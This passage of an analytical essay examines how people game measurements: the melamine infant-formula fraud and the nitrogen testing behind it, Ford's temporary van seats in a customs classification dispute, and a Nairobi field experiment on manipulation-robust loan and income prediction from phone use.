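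These figures allow a rough estimate of what the faking cost. According to the trade news service eFeedLink (2009), Zhang's sales brought in 6.83 million yuan, which works out to at most about 11 yuan a kilogram. At that price, Geng's 434 kilograms would have cost about 4,900 yuan, or roughly $700. If the powder had been pure melamine, it could have hidden about 58 tonnes of water in milk with 32 grams of protein per kilogram. But it also contained starch. If it was half melamine and hid 29 tonnes, it would have paid for itself at any milk price above about 0.17 yuan (two or three US cents) per kilogram.

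The dose for each child was large. Melamine isn't very poisonous in a single dose, and the body excretes it within hours, but at high concentrations it forms crystals in the urinary tract. Infants who drank the most contaminated brand took in an estimated 40 to 120 times the daily amount that WHO's experts considered tolerable. In one group of 25 affected children, half had been drinking contaminated formula for eight months or more.

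By December 1, 2008, the Chinese Ministry of Health had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had needed hospital treatment and six had died. Later Chinese reports give more than 300,000. The true number may well be higher, because many children had stones without symptoms. In one screening of 2,085 children, 348 had stones, and only a quarter of those 348 had symptoms.

Sick children exposed this fraud, as sick pets had exposed the earlier one, but the warning took much longer to get out. Parents were complaining to Sanlu by December 2007, and the first child died on May 1, 2008. The company detected melamine in June and told the local government in August, but the provincial government learned of it only on September 9. Twenty-two manufacturers turned out to be selling contaminated formula.

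Sanlu was at first deceived by the disguised milk, but by August it was knowingly selling formula made from it. A provincial laboratory confirmed the contamination on August 1, and over the next six weeks the company made another 904 tonnes of tainted formula and sold 813, a court heard, according to SHINE's *2 get death for their roles in melamine milk scandal*. A better test of incoming milk could have prevented the initial deception but not these later sales, because Sanlu already knew about the contamination.

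In January 2009, courts in Hebei sentenced 21 people. They gave Sanlu's former chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, life in prison and fined the company 49 million yuan. Zhang and Geng received death sentences, and both men were executed that November.

### Checking for melamine

The most direct response was to test for melamine itself. That requires a legal limit, since traces of melamine get into food from dishware and packaging. Some countries tried to allow none at all, but in practice this means allowing any amount too small for the laboratory's method to detect. In 2010 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, set maximum levels of 1 milligram per kilogram for powdered infant formula and 2.5 milligrams per kilogram for other food and animal feed, according to WHO's *International experts limit melamine levels in food* (2010). Two years later it added a limit of 0.15 milligrams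 per kilogram for liquid infant milk, according to UN News' *UN food standards body sets new regulations to help improve consumer health* (2012).

The limit for powdered formula allows accidental traces of melamine but almost no deliberate adulteration. In a Canadian survey of 80 local formula products, the highest level was about 0.35 milligrams per kilogram, whereas Sanlu's formula reached 2,563. One milligram of melamine adds only about four milligrams to the apparent protein in a kilogram of powder, too little to make fraud worthwhile.

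A broader remedy predates the scandal. In 2001 the International Organization for Standardization published separate methods for measuring protein nitrogen and non-protein nitrogen in milk, in the same series as its *Milk* (2001). The procedure in *Amino Acid Composition of Milk from Cow, Sheep and Goat* is typical. A technician adds trichloroacetic acid to make the protein clump, separates the solid from the liquid and runs the Kjeldahl test on each. Urea and melamine stay in the liquid, so their nitrogen no longer counts as protein.

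The separation also makes adulteration much easier to notice. If Geng's powder had been pure melamine, it would have added about 0.32 grams of nitrogen to each kilogram of milk. That is only 6% of the total nitrogen, but based on the urea figures above, it could have doubled or tripled the nitrogen outside the protein. The drawback is that each sample takes more work.

The test for total nitrogen is still the trade standard. The current Kjeldahl standard for dairy products is ISO's *Milk and milk products* (2014), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2022. It covers milk-based infant formula, according to the International Dairy Federation's listing. In 2019, WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization convened experts on formula to discuss which factor to use for converting nitrogen to protein. The test remains useful because total nitrogen is a good guide to protein in milk that nobody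 has tampered with, and a laboratory can test for melamine alongside it.

### The next adulterant

A melamine test does not detect other cheap sources of nitrogen. A 2026 review by Acharya, Nair and Abdul Salam, *Quality Analysis and Detection of Adulterants and Contaminations in Milk/Milk Powder*, lists urea and ammonium sulfate among the substances people add to milk. The table uses the factor of 6.38 and the same milk as before, with 32 grams of protein per kilogram.

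| Substance | Nitrogen by mass | Protein reading from 1 g | Amount that hides 10% added water, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine | 67% | 4.3 g | 0.75 g |
| Urea | 47% | 3.0 g | 1.1 g |
| Ammonium sulfate | 21% | 1.4 g | 2.4 g |
| Milk protein | 15.7% | 1.0 g | 3.2 g |

A supplier who had to give up melamine could switch to urea and use about 40% more of it. Testing for added urea is also difficult because milk naturally contains urea. A supplier could raise the level from 200 to 400 parts per million without leaving the normal range, although that would hide only about 2% added water.

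Separating out the protein deals with all three chemicals and any similar ones that nobody has thought of yet. It would not catch a supplier who added a cheaper protein, such as whey, because the milk would then contain as much protein as the test reported. Adding whey would be an improvement if the buyer cares only about total protein, but gaming if the buyer wanted the usual mixture of milk proteins.

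Food chemists distinguish targeted tests, which check for a named substance, from untargeted ones, which compare a sample with a model of the genuine food and flag whatever doesn't fit. Much of the recent work uses spectroscopy, in which an instrument shines light on a sample and records a pattern that depends on its whole composition. Spectroscopy seems well suited to untargeted testing, but researchers often train their programs on adulterants they have picked in advance. *Detection and Quantification of Corn Starch and Wheat Flour as Adulterants* does this for two fillers in milk powder. Acharya and colleagues call for a rapid test that can cover many adulterants at once, which would help but could still miss any it wasn't designed to detect.

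Some methods could also detect unfamiliar adulterants. *Detection of Adulterants in Powdered Foods Using Near-Infrared Spectroscopy and Chemometrics* includes a study of turmeric that used SIMCA, which models each class separately and can therefore reject a sample that belongs to none of them. SIMCA was 97.4% accurate, but the adulterant was a dye the researchers already had in mind, so the figure is a poor guide to how SIMCA would handle an unfamiliar one.

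Sensitivity is another problem, because melamine works in tiny amounts, whereas fillers are profitable only in bulk. In studies of corn starch in turmeric, near-infrared models estimated the starch content with a typical error of 0.23 to 1.3 percentage points, according to *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety*. The median melamine content of 40 Sanlu powders collected from children's homes was 0.19%. A method tuned to melamine in milk may do better, but an error of that size would hide the contamination that made those children ill. An untargeted test might more easily detect the added water, which dilutes the milk's sugar and minerals along with its protein. But cheats can get around that too with "synthetic milk", a mixture that imitates the composition of real milk.

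Even a sensitive untargeted test would raise many false alarms, because unadulterated milk varies with the breed, the season and the feed. Suppose one load in 1,000 is adulterated, and the test flags 90% of those and 2% of good loads. Out of 100,000 loads, it flags 90 bad ones and 1,998 good ones. Chromatography and mass spectrometry are precise but slow and expensive, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Dairy Quality Assessment* recommends them for confirming suspicions more than for screening. Testing only the roughly 2,100 flagged loads this way is far cheaper than testing all 100,000, but the chemists still have to work out what to look for. If they find nothing, the dairy must either accept the flagged loads or reject about 22 good ones for every bad one.

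## Cargo vans imported as passenger vehicles

Between 2009 and 2013, Ford imported cargo vans from Turkey with back seats in them. Unlike melamine, which stays in milk until someone drinks it, the seats stayed only until customs released the vans, when workers at the port removed and discarded them. Ford and the US government spent about twelve years disputing whether the seats made the vans passenger vehicles.

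The seats were meant to avoid a 25% US duty on trucks, still known as the "chicken tax" because the United States imposed it in response to Europe raising its duty on American chicken in the 1960s. The duty on passenger vehicles was 2.5%. An importer would owe $4,000 on a cargo van with a declared value of $16,000, but $400 if it was classified as a passenger vehicle. Disguising the van would save money if the disguise cost less than $3,600.

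### The temporary seats

The facts in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017) were mostly undisputed. Ford sold the Transit Connect in America as a wagon, with a back seat for three, and as a van, with cargo space behind the front seats. It built both on the same production line, imported both with a second row of seats, and declared both as passenger vehicles. After customs released the vans, but before they left the port, a contractor removed the back seats and seat belts, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat on top. On some vans it also replaced the side windows with solid panels.

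Customs officers watched the seat being removed in less than a minute and the new floor being installed within five, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal Advice; Classification of cargo vehicles* (2013). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) records that Ford signed the contract to discard all of these seats before the vans were ordered or built. Ford had considered shipping the seats back to Turkey for reuse, but Turkish customs law did not allow it.

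Ford made the vans' seats cheaper over time. The first vans had the same kind of seat as the wagon. A later version had no headrests and no mechanism to hold the seat when it was folded forward. The next version had cheaper fabric, a bare metal frame, and only three of the original seven seatback wires that helped support the passenger's back. An engineer at the Turkish plant wrote to a colleague that the seats "will be scrapped in US, will not be used anytime", though they still had to meet the legal requirements. The seats kept their seat belts and child-seat anchors, and Ford certified that the vans met federal safety standards.

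Ford could leave out anything the van didn't need at the port, since no passenger would ever use the rear seats. But each saving made the van less like the wagon. The missing headrests and cheap fabric later counted against Ford in court, much as a painted rube can be identified by its hardness.

Between March 2010 and November 2012, customs finalized the duty on 477 entries (shipments declared together) that contained Ford Transit Connects classed as passenger vehicles. It let 446 of them through without review, and no import specialist physically inspected the vehicles in the other 31. In the winter of 2011–12, three specialists in Baltimore went over an entry as part of a colleague's training. Their supervisor noticed that the passenger version seemed to have a back seat and the cargo version didn't. They studied Ford's website, went to the port, and worked out that a 6 or 7 as the sixth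 character of the vehicle identification number meant a two-seat cargo van, while a 9 meant a five-seat wagon.

Ford could declare the vans to customs as passenger vehicles but, unlike the melamine sellers, it had to tell buyers what they were really getting. It advertised the vans as cargo vans, so anyone who compared the advertising with the customs declaration could see the mismatch.

In January 2013 U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that Ford's vans were cargo vans and charged a 25% duty. It found that the seats were present only before importation and had no apparent purpose except to claim the lower duty, and that the vans' identity was "fixed from the time of manufacture". Ford protested, and in August it sued over a single entry that had reached Baltimore on December 26, 2011.

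### Ford's argument

Tariff law puts vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" under heading 8703 and those "for the transport of goods" under heading 8704. In a 1994 case about the Nissan Pathfinder, the Federal Circuit, which hears customs appeals, held that heading 8703 applies only if the purpose of carrying people outweighs that of carrying goods. A vehicle designed equally for both therefore falls under heading 8704.

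Ford's case can be set out in five steps:

1. Customs must classify a vehicle in the condition in which it arrives.
2. The vans arrived with back seats, seat belts and side windows.
3. An importer may give goods a feature purely to pay a lower duty.
4. The seats were real seats in plain view, so they were not a disguise.
5. A van with these features is principally designed for the transport of persons.

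The rule about condition on arrival goes back to at least 1891, when the Supreme Court said that customs must go by the imported article itself so that duties are uniform. Two officers in different ports should charge the same duty on the same van without having to find out the owner's plans for it.

The freedom to design goods for a lower duty, known as tariff engineering, is just as well established. In another 1891 case, a manufacturer put 6% cotton into woollen garments because pure wool carried a higher duty. The customs collector called this an attempt to defraud the revenue, but the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was within his rights.

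But an importer may not use "disguise or artifice" to make goods look like something they aren't. A year earlier, the Court had dealt with an importer who packed good tobacco inside a bale of poor tobacco and tried to pay the lower rate on the whole bale. The government argued that Ford's seats were a similar disguise. It also argued that a van nobody could order with a back seat wasn't designed for passengers, even if it arrived with one.

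### Where older cases drew the line

The importers in all these cases wanted to save duty, so that motive doesn't distinguish the unlawful ones. In *Merritt v. Welsh*, decided in 1881, importers had brought in sugar that the maker had darkened with molasses because lighter sugar carried a higher duty. The Supreme Court saw no fraud so long as the goods were "freely and honestly exposed to the officers of customs". This test distinguishes the sugar from the tobacco fairly well, since an officer could see dark sugar but couldn't see good leaf in the middle of a bale. An officer could also see the seats in Ford's vans, but not that Ford was about to remove them.

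The Court of International Trade noted that the changes to the sugar and the garments were permanent, unlike Ford's. But the Supreme Court has let an importer benefit from a temporary condition. In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), a woman had worn 37 pearls as a necklace before importing them from France unstrung, in five lots. She had them strung again after delivery. Customs charged the duty on strung pearls. The Court disagreed because the pearls were loose when they arrived, even though they had been strung before and were meant to be strung again.

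In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed an importer to pay the duty on gunstocks alone, although he had arranged for someone else to import the barrels and planned to join them. Five years later an appeals court required an importer who had brought in stocks and barrels on the same ship to pay the duty on whole guns. A version of the first importer's method is still in use. Companies have avoided the 25% truck duty by importing the cab and chassis separately from the cargo body and assembling the truck in America, the customs lawyer John Peterson says in Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans*.

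The closest precedent to Ford's seats is a case about molasses. Heartland By-Products imported sugar syrup with molasses added, then removed the molasses. Syrup with more than 6% non-sugar solids was exempt from an import quota, and the molasses put it over that limit. In 2001 the Federal Circuit sided with customs on narrow grounds, deferring to the agency's view that molasses was a "foreign substance", which the tariff didn't count toward the 6%. Judge Friedman went further in a separate opinion. He wrote that adding and removing the molasses served no manufacturing or commercial purpose, so the result was a "fictitious product" and the scheme was artifice.

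Customs similarly asks whether anyone sells an article in the condition in which it arrives. This test fits the older cases better than permanence does. People trade in loose pearls and part-cotton garments, but Heartland had no market for syrup full of molasses. For the vans, though, the answer depends on how one describes them. Ford said there was a real market for passenger vans, but the government replied that there was none for this van with this seat, which no customer could order.

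### Two courts and one van

In August 2017 Judge Mark Barnett of the Court of International Trade ruled for Ford, declining to follow Friedman's separate opinion, which wasn't binding. Barnett reasoned that manufacturers may make their goods as they please, and that classification would become slow and unpredictable if customs officers had to judge which steps in a factory were genuine. He also found that earlier cases of disguise involved somebody concealing goods after making them, whereas Ford had built the seat into the van. He decided that the seat, as it arrived, was "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one", and that Ford's plan to remove it didn't matter.

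The Federal Circuit reversed the lower court in June 2019. It kept the rule about condition on arrival but read the heading differently. The court reasoned that "designed" means intended or planned, so deciding whether a vehicle is principally designed for people requires asking what it is meant for. It compared an earlier case about "wood screws", which are made of metal and can only be identified by knowing what they are for.

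Ford objected that considering its plans for the vans indirectly brought in events after importation. The court answered that the plans existed before the vans arrived, so considering them didn't mean judging the vans by what happened later. Ford also cited a 1998 case in which the same court had refused to consider a bicycle maker's intentions. But the tariff provision in that case concerned bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tires, and the court had read it to depend on which tires would fit.

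The two courts looked at the same features and weighed them differently:

| Feature of the van | U.S. Court of International Trade | U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis shared with the Ford Focus, a passenger car | for passengers | for passengers |
| Side and rear doors | for passengers | mostly for passengers, but Ford advertised the rear doors for loading cargo |
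| Load rating 40 pounds above the wagon's | little weight | little weight |
| Back seat | works as a seat, so for passengers | meant for removal, so for cargo |
| No rear vents, handholds or side airbags | little weight | for cargo |
| Advertised and delivered as a two-seat van | irrelevant | strongly for cargo |

The missing vents, handholds and airbags that the Federal Circuit cited are weak evidence, because the wagon lacked them too and everyone agreed that it was a passenger vehicle. The contract to discard the seats is much better evidence, since it shows what Ford intended before the vans existed. It is hard to see how Ford could have won once a court may consider intention.

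The ruling is narrower than it may look. The court called the seats a "sham", but said in a footnote that it did not need to decide whether they were a disguise or artifice, because the wording of the heading was enough. Trade Law Daily nevertheless reports that the court found them to be an artifice. The court also described the case as one of "the very limited circumstances" in which intended use matters for a heading that names a kind of article. The customs-law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) concludes that the law on tariff engineering is unchanged. That seems right, because an importer whose goods fall under a heading with no reference to purpose can still rely on the sugar and pearl cases.

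### The settlement

Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, were more concerned about the decision and supported Ford's request for a rehearing. In their brief, they argued that the decision upended settled principles and warned that it would invite arbitrary decisions by customs, a worry close to Barnett's. The Federal Circuit refused the request in October 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

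In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million, of which about $183.5 million was unpaid duty and the rest was penalties. The courts had already settled which duty applied, but not whether Ford should also pay a penalty. The government alleged that Ford had used "sham rear seats" to make cargo vans appear to be passenger vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. The settlement also covered separate claims that Ford had declared too low a value for some vehicles, so the $183.5 million doesn't show how much Ford saved through the seats alone.

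The settlement is poor evidence that Ford set out to deceive anyone. Ford admitted no liability. It told UPI that it "strongly disagrees" with many of the government's characterizations and had settled to move on from a "complex, decade-old dispute". The Justice Department said in its announcement that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability. Torres Trade Law notes that the law behind the settlement covers negligence as well as fraud, and Peterson thought the size of the penalty was typical of simple negligence.

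Peterson was more struck by another term, which he called a first. For five years, Ford must ask customs for a ruling on certain vehicles that it hasn't imported before. Such rulings can be quick. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of motor vehicles from Mexico and Canada* (2024), issued on November 21, answered a request for Ford dated October 28, 2024, about the Bronco Sport and other vehicles. That request may have had nothing to do with the settlement. A feature that lasts only until the vehicle clears customs is unlikely to help an importer that has to describe its plans in advance.

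### A feature for one moment

Unlike barnyard grass, which has to look like rice for as long as farmers are weeding, Ford's seat had to look like a seat only until customs released the van. The van's buyer never had to put up with it. A temporary disguise can be cheap even when the feature would be a nuisance to keep. Customs classifies goods by their condition on arrival, which makes such a disguise easier because every importer knows exactly when the test will happen.

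Customs law can already deal with temporary features, because some headings classify goods by their actual use. The importer must intend that use at the time of importation, put the goods to that use, and prove it within three years. Under such a rule, Ford would have gained nothing from a seat that it threw away at the port. But all importers, including honest ones, would have to track their goods after sale and do the paperwork. Ford alone imported more than 160,000 Transit Connects, according to a government count reported by UPI. Heading 8703 doesn't depend on actual use, and none of the parties claimed that it did.

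### What counted as a passenger vehicle

Ford and US Customs disagreed about what the target property was, whereas a dairy that tests for nitrogen clearly doesn't want nitrogen for its own sake. If a passenger vehicle is one that arrives equipped to carry passengers, Ford's vans had the target property for as long as the law required, and fitting the seats was improvement. If it is a vehicle meant to carry passengers, the vans never had the property, and fitting the seats was gaming.

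A scanner could detect which of the two metals each object on the factory worker's belt held, but it couldn't have settled whether Ford's vans were cargo or passenger vehicles. That distinction exists because of a law, and the 25% duty on cargo vehicles began as retaliation in a trade dispute over chicken. This history doesn't settle how a court should classify a van that has a back seat only during its sea voyage. When Barnett ruled for Ford, he knew that the seats would be scrapped, but he thought the law required him to ignore it.

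The legal classification of goods can change even when the goods do not, as a ruling of January 2026 shows. In 2001, customs classified the Micro Truk, a small truck with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, as a "works truck" of the sort used in factories and airports. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Revocation of HQ 965246 and HQ 964598* (2026) accepted the old description of the truck but moved it to heading 8704, which carries a 25% duty. Its makers advertised it for work outside factories: landscaping, food delivery and carrying injured players off sports fields. The agency didn't allege any disguise. It also gave no weight to a letter in which the federal road-safety agency had found that the Micro Truk wasn't a "motor vehicle". Customs explained that this finding was true for road safety but had no bearing on the tariff.

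## Predicting income from phone use in Kenya

Ford fitted its seats because they cost less than the duty they saved. Anyone who knows how a test works can make the same comparison, including people whom lenders judge by software. In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through apps that record how customers use their phones, and in 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. The target property is whether a customer will repay, and the proxy features are habits the customer can change, such as how many calls they make.

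Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out how one lender's software approved loans. After several months, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The economists ran an experiment in Nairobi to find out how easily ordinary people can change their phone habits, and whether a lender who knows this can write a better rule for approving loans.

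### A published cutoff

The experiment builds on *strategic classification*, a theory named after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In their model, the sorter first publishes a rule. People then change their features if the benefit of a favourable verdict outweighs the burden of changing. The true label, such as whether a person will repay, stays the same, so every change to the features in this model is gaming.

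Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score, and the applicants who will repay are exactly those who would score 600 or more without trying. Raising a score takes effort, and a loan is worth 100 points of effort to everyone. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone above 500 passes, including people who won't repay. If it raises the cutoff to 700, only people above 600 find the effort worthwhile, so the people who pass are those who will repay.

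| Natural score | Will repay | Cutoff of 600 | Cutoff of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | no | fails | fails |
| 550 | no | adds 50 points and passes | fails |
| 650 | yes | passes without effort | adds 50 points and passes |
| 750 | yes | passes without effort | passes without effort |

The drawback is that qualified people with scores between 600 and 699 now have to work for a loan they used to get without effort. If equal numbers of people have each score, the total effort is the same under both cutoffs, but with the higher cutoff it comes from people who will repay instead of people who won't.

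In the 2019 paper *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Smitha Milli and colleagues call the effort a rule requires of qualified people its *social burden*. In their model, when a lender raises the cutoff to gain accuracy, this burden usually rises and never falls. It is heaviest for groups who find it harder to raise their scores.

The lender also has to know how many points people will make the effort to add to their scores. If they will add up to 150 to get a loan, a cutoff of 700 lets in everyone above 550. If they will add only 50, qualified people between 600 and 649 give up, and the lender loses good customers. If half will add 150 and half only 50, a cutoff of 700 leads to both mistakes. Raising the cutoff would turn away more good customers, and lowering it would let in more bad ones.

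Finding the best rule is easy in this example because the lender only has to choose one number. With many features, each adjustment to the rule can change who can pass and which features they would alter to do it. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also gave a fast method for certain cases, including those where the difficulty of changing features depends only on the difference between where a person starts and ends on a single scale, as it does for the loan score.

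### Paying people to text

The researchers enrolled 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called and texted, which apps they opened and how full they kept the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards by mobile money instead.

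In control weeks, participants earned the same amount whatever they did, so the researchers could see their natural habits. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour. One offer was 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent after 6 p.m., up to 1,000 shillings. A few offers deducted money for a behaviour instead. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute the average change in a behaviour to the reward.

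They assumed that each further step away from a natural habit is harder than the last. Changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard it is to fake. If the app pays β cents per unit, a person earns β*d* and does best by choosing

*d* = β/*c*.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that *c* is about 0.035 for sending texts. A typical person paid one cent per text should therefore send about 29 extra texts a week, earning 29 cents for about 14 cents' worth of effort. The table applies the same formula to other behaviours.

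| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Extra per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with numbers not in contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts are cheap to send and easy to request from friends, while calls use more airtime. One long call does little to raise the average length of a person's evening calls unless they make few others. The behaviours can also affect one another. When the app paid participants for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call them.

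The estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, each cent of reward added 24.5 texts but only 0.5 to the number of people called during working hours, a 49-fold difference. The 2023 draft of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (first version 2018) gives the texting figure a standard error of 3.2. The 2025 draft raises this to 16.1 by accounting for the similarity between one person's weeks, so the true ratio could be very different from 49. A test of all the behaviours together still leaves little doubt that people respond to the rewards.

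People also differ in how easily they can change their habits. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier on average. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Giving cheap behaviours less weight

The researchers then wrote rules to predict a person's characteristics from phone use. For the ordinary rules they used LASSO, a standard method that predicts with a weighted sum of features and drops the least useful ones. They fitted it to data from the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to change their phone use.

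The *manipulation-robust* rules are also weighted sums, but the researchers chose the weights by predicting how people would respond to them. Let *x* be a person's natural behaviour, *y* the payment that the person should get, β the weights and *C* the costs of faking. The person's behaviour will shift to *x* + *C*⁻¹β, so the researchers looked for the fixed amount α and the weights β that minimize the average of

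(*y* − α − β′(*x* + *C*⁻¹β))².

An ordinary fit leaves out *C*⁻¹β, the change in people's behaviour in response to the rule. Adversarial training prepares image classifiers for manipulation in a similar way, by fitting them to altered images. The researchers limited every rule to three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen.

For income, the two rules came out as follows, in cents of payment per text or call:

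| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule cuts the penalty for sending a text by 73% but the reward for making a call by only 13%, because calls are harder to fake. It also stops counting texts received and counts evening texts instead, which are somewhat harder to change.

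By the formula above, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and 3 fewer under the robust one. With the other behaviours included, gaming would raise the payment by about 5 cents under the ordinary rule and 1 cent under the robust one. Both amounts are tiny compared with a payment of around $3, and if everyone gained the same 5 cents, the researchers could pay everyone 5 cents less. Gaming does harm because some people do more of it than others. A low earner who is good at gaming may look richer than a high earner who doesn't bother. For the same reason, no single cutoff worked for loan applicants who would make different amounts of effort.

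Raising the cutoff in the loan example made qualified people work harder, but putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to change reduces the effort people spend. On these estimates, a typical person would spend under 3 cents' worth of effort a week on gaming the ordinary income rule and well under 1 cent on the robust one. The robust rules are slightly less accurate for honest participants. When the researchers applied the rules to the control weeks, the robust rules made errors about 2% larger on average, because texting habits do help predict income when people aren't trying to change them.

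### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last phase, the app offered rewards for seeming to be a certain kind of person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Other messages concerned intelligence, marital status, technical skill, number of friends and how much people used their phones. The experiment randomly varied whether an ordinary or a robust rule determined a participant's payment, and whether that rule was secret or disclosed. Participants with a disclosed rule saw the formula in plain language, plus sliders that showed how much different habits would earn. The others saw only the target and the maximum reward.

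The researchers compared each payment with what the person should have received, based on characteristics they had measured earlier. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) across all outcomes, as Björkegren and colleagues report them in 2026, with the percentages worked out from them:

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed | Increase from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
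| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules' error was 51 cents smaller (p = 0.021, according to the 2025 draft). When the rules were secret, the difference was only 7 cents and could easily be due to chance. For the income rules alone, the robust rule did 19 cents better when disclosed, but this result is far from significant, with only 90 and 74 weekly observations.

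Earlier drafts give different figures for the loss from disclosure. The 2023 draft gives 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. Its main results cover only income and intelligence, while those in later versions cover every outcome, which probably explains much of the change. The 2025 draft gives 23% and 9.3%, but the 9.3% compares a disclosed robust rule with a secret *ordinary* one. That is the right comparison for a lender who switches to a robust rule and publishes it at the same time. The robust rules themselves lost 11% when disclosed.

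Keeping the rule secret worked partly because people were bad at guessing what it rewarded. Participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could easily have been due to chance. Across all outcomes, about 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction when the rules were secret, compared with about 75% when they were disclosed.

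One check in the 2026 appendix makes it much less certain that disclosing a rule increases its error. The check excludes participants who had earlier received a reward for one of the behaviours in the rule, because the researchers had used their responses to estimate the costs. The ordinary rules then have an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, and the robust rules have errors of $4.41 and $4.11. The robust rules are still more accurate, but disclosure seems to reduce the error of both kinds.

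That is probably noise, because the standard error on the $5.12 is 45 cents. But the check removed only about one in seven of the observations under secret rules, so the 23% evidently depends a lot on who is in the sample. The advantage of robust rules once disclosed, 57 cents in this check, is more reliable.

The researchers chose outcomes partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, so the advantage of robust rules may be smaller for outcomes chosen at random. However, most of the robust rules contained a mistake in how they handled differences in gaming ability, which may have reduced their measured advantage. The researchers calculated that the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from a corrected one. The trial had other problems, including a server failure that lost a week of data.

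A lender that relies on secrecy may not be able to keep its rule secret. The man with 30 SIM cards worked one out in only a few months, and EU data protection law requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The robust rules did at least as well as the ordinary ones whether or not participants knew the rules, so a lender could use a robust rule without knowing how long it would stay secret.

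### Easier ways to harden a rule

Measuring how hard each behaviour is to fake took the researchers months of weekly payments. Many companies use a simpler method and refit their rules as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues tested this on a simulated population in which gaming matters a great deal. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded. Refitting it to their new behaviour reduced the error to 1,491, but refitting it again raised the error to 4,215, as the rule swung between relying on an easily faked feature and nearly ignoring it. A robust rule had an error of 6.9.

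Refitting works better if the company keeps all its old data. In the same simulation, the error fell to 8.6 by the fourth version of the rule and eventually settled at 7.2. With the costs from Kenya, refitting performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse, slightly for income and more for intelligence. The company would also make bad decisions during the early rounds.

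Another option is to ignore the features that are easiest to fake. The 2026 appendix tries this by fitting an ordinary rule to only the costlier half of the behaviours. Based on the estimated costs, it predicts these errors for disclosed rules:

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Ordinary, costlier half of behaviours only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Robust, with costs guessed in a survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |
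| Robust, with measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, dropping the cheap behaviours achieves 96% of what the full method does. For intelligence, dropping them is very slightly worse than doing nothing, because they were useful. The researchers present this as a reason to prefer their method, which can still learn something from a cheap behaviour. But a lender might reasonably decide that a difference of one cent isn't worth the trouble, though it would still need some idea of which behaviours are cheap.

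The researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, how much a typical Kenyan would change various habits for money. For seven behaviours whose measured costs differed by a factor of about 100, the costs implied by the answers differed by a factor of only 1.5. Yet for income, a robust rule based on these answers gets about four-fifths of the predicted improvement. It seems that a rule that allows for some gaming can do fairly well even when its author has misjudged how much to expect. None of these predictions has been tested on real participants, though.

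One respondent noticed that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and the reward is 2 cents a second, a person can profit by calling a friend and leaving the line open all day.

### Gaming, improvement and causes

Strategic classification assumes that people can't change their true labels. When they can, a sorter may want to encourage it, which requires knowing what causes the labels to change. Whether a change is gaming or improvement depends on its effect on the target property. In their 2020 paper *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, not just knowing which features predict the target.

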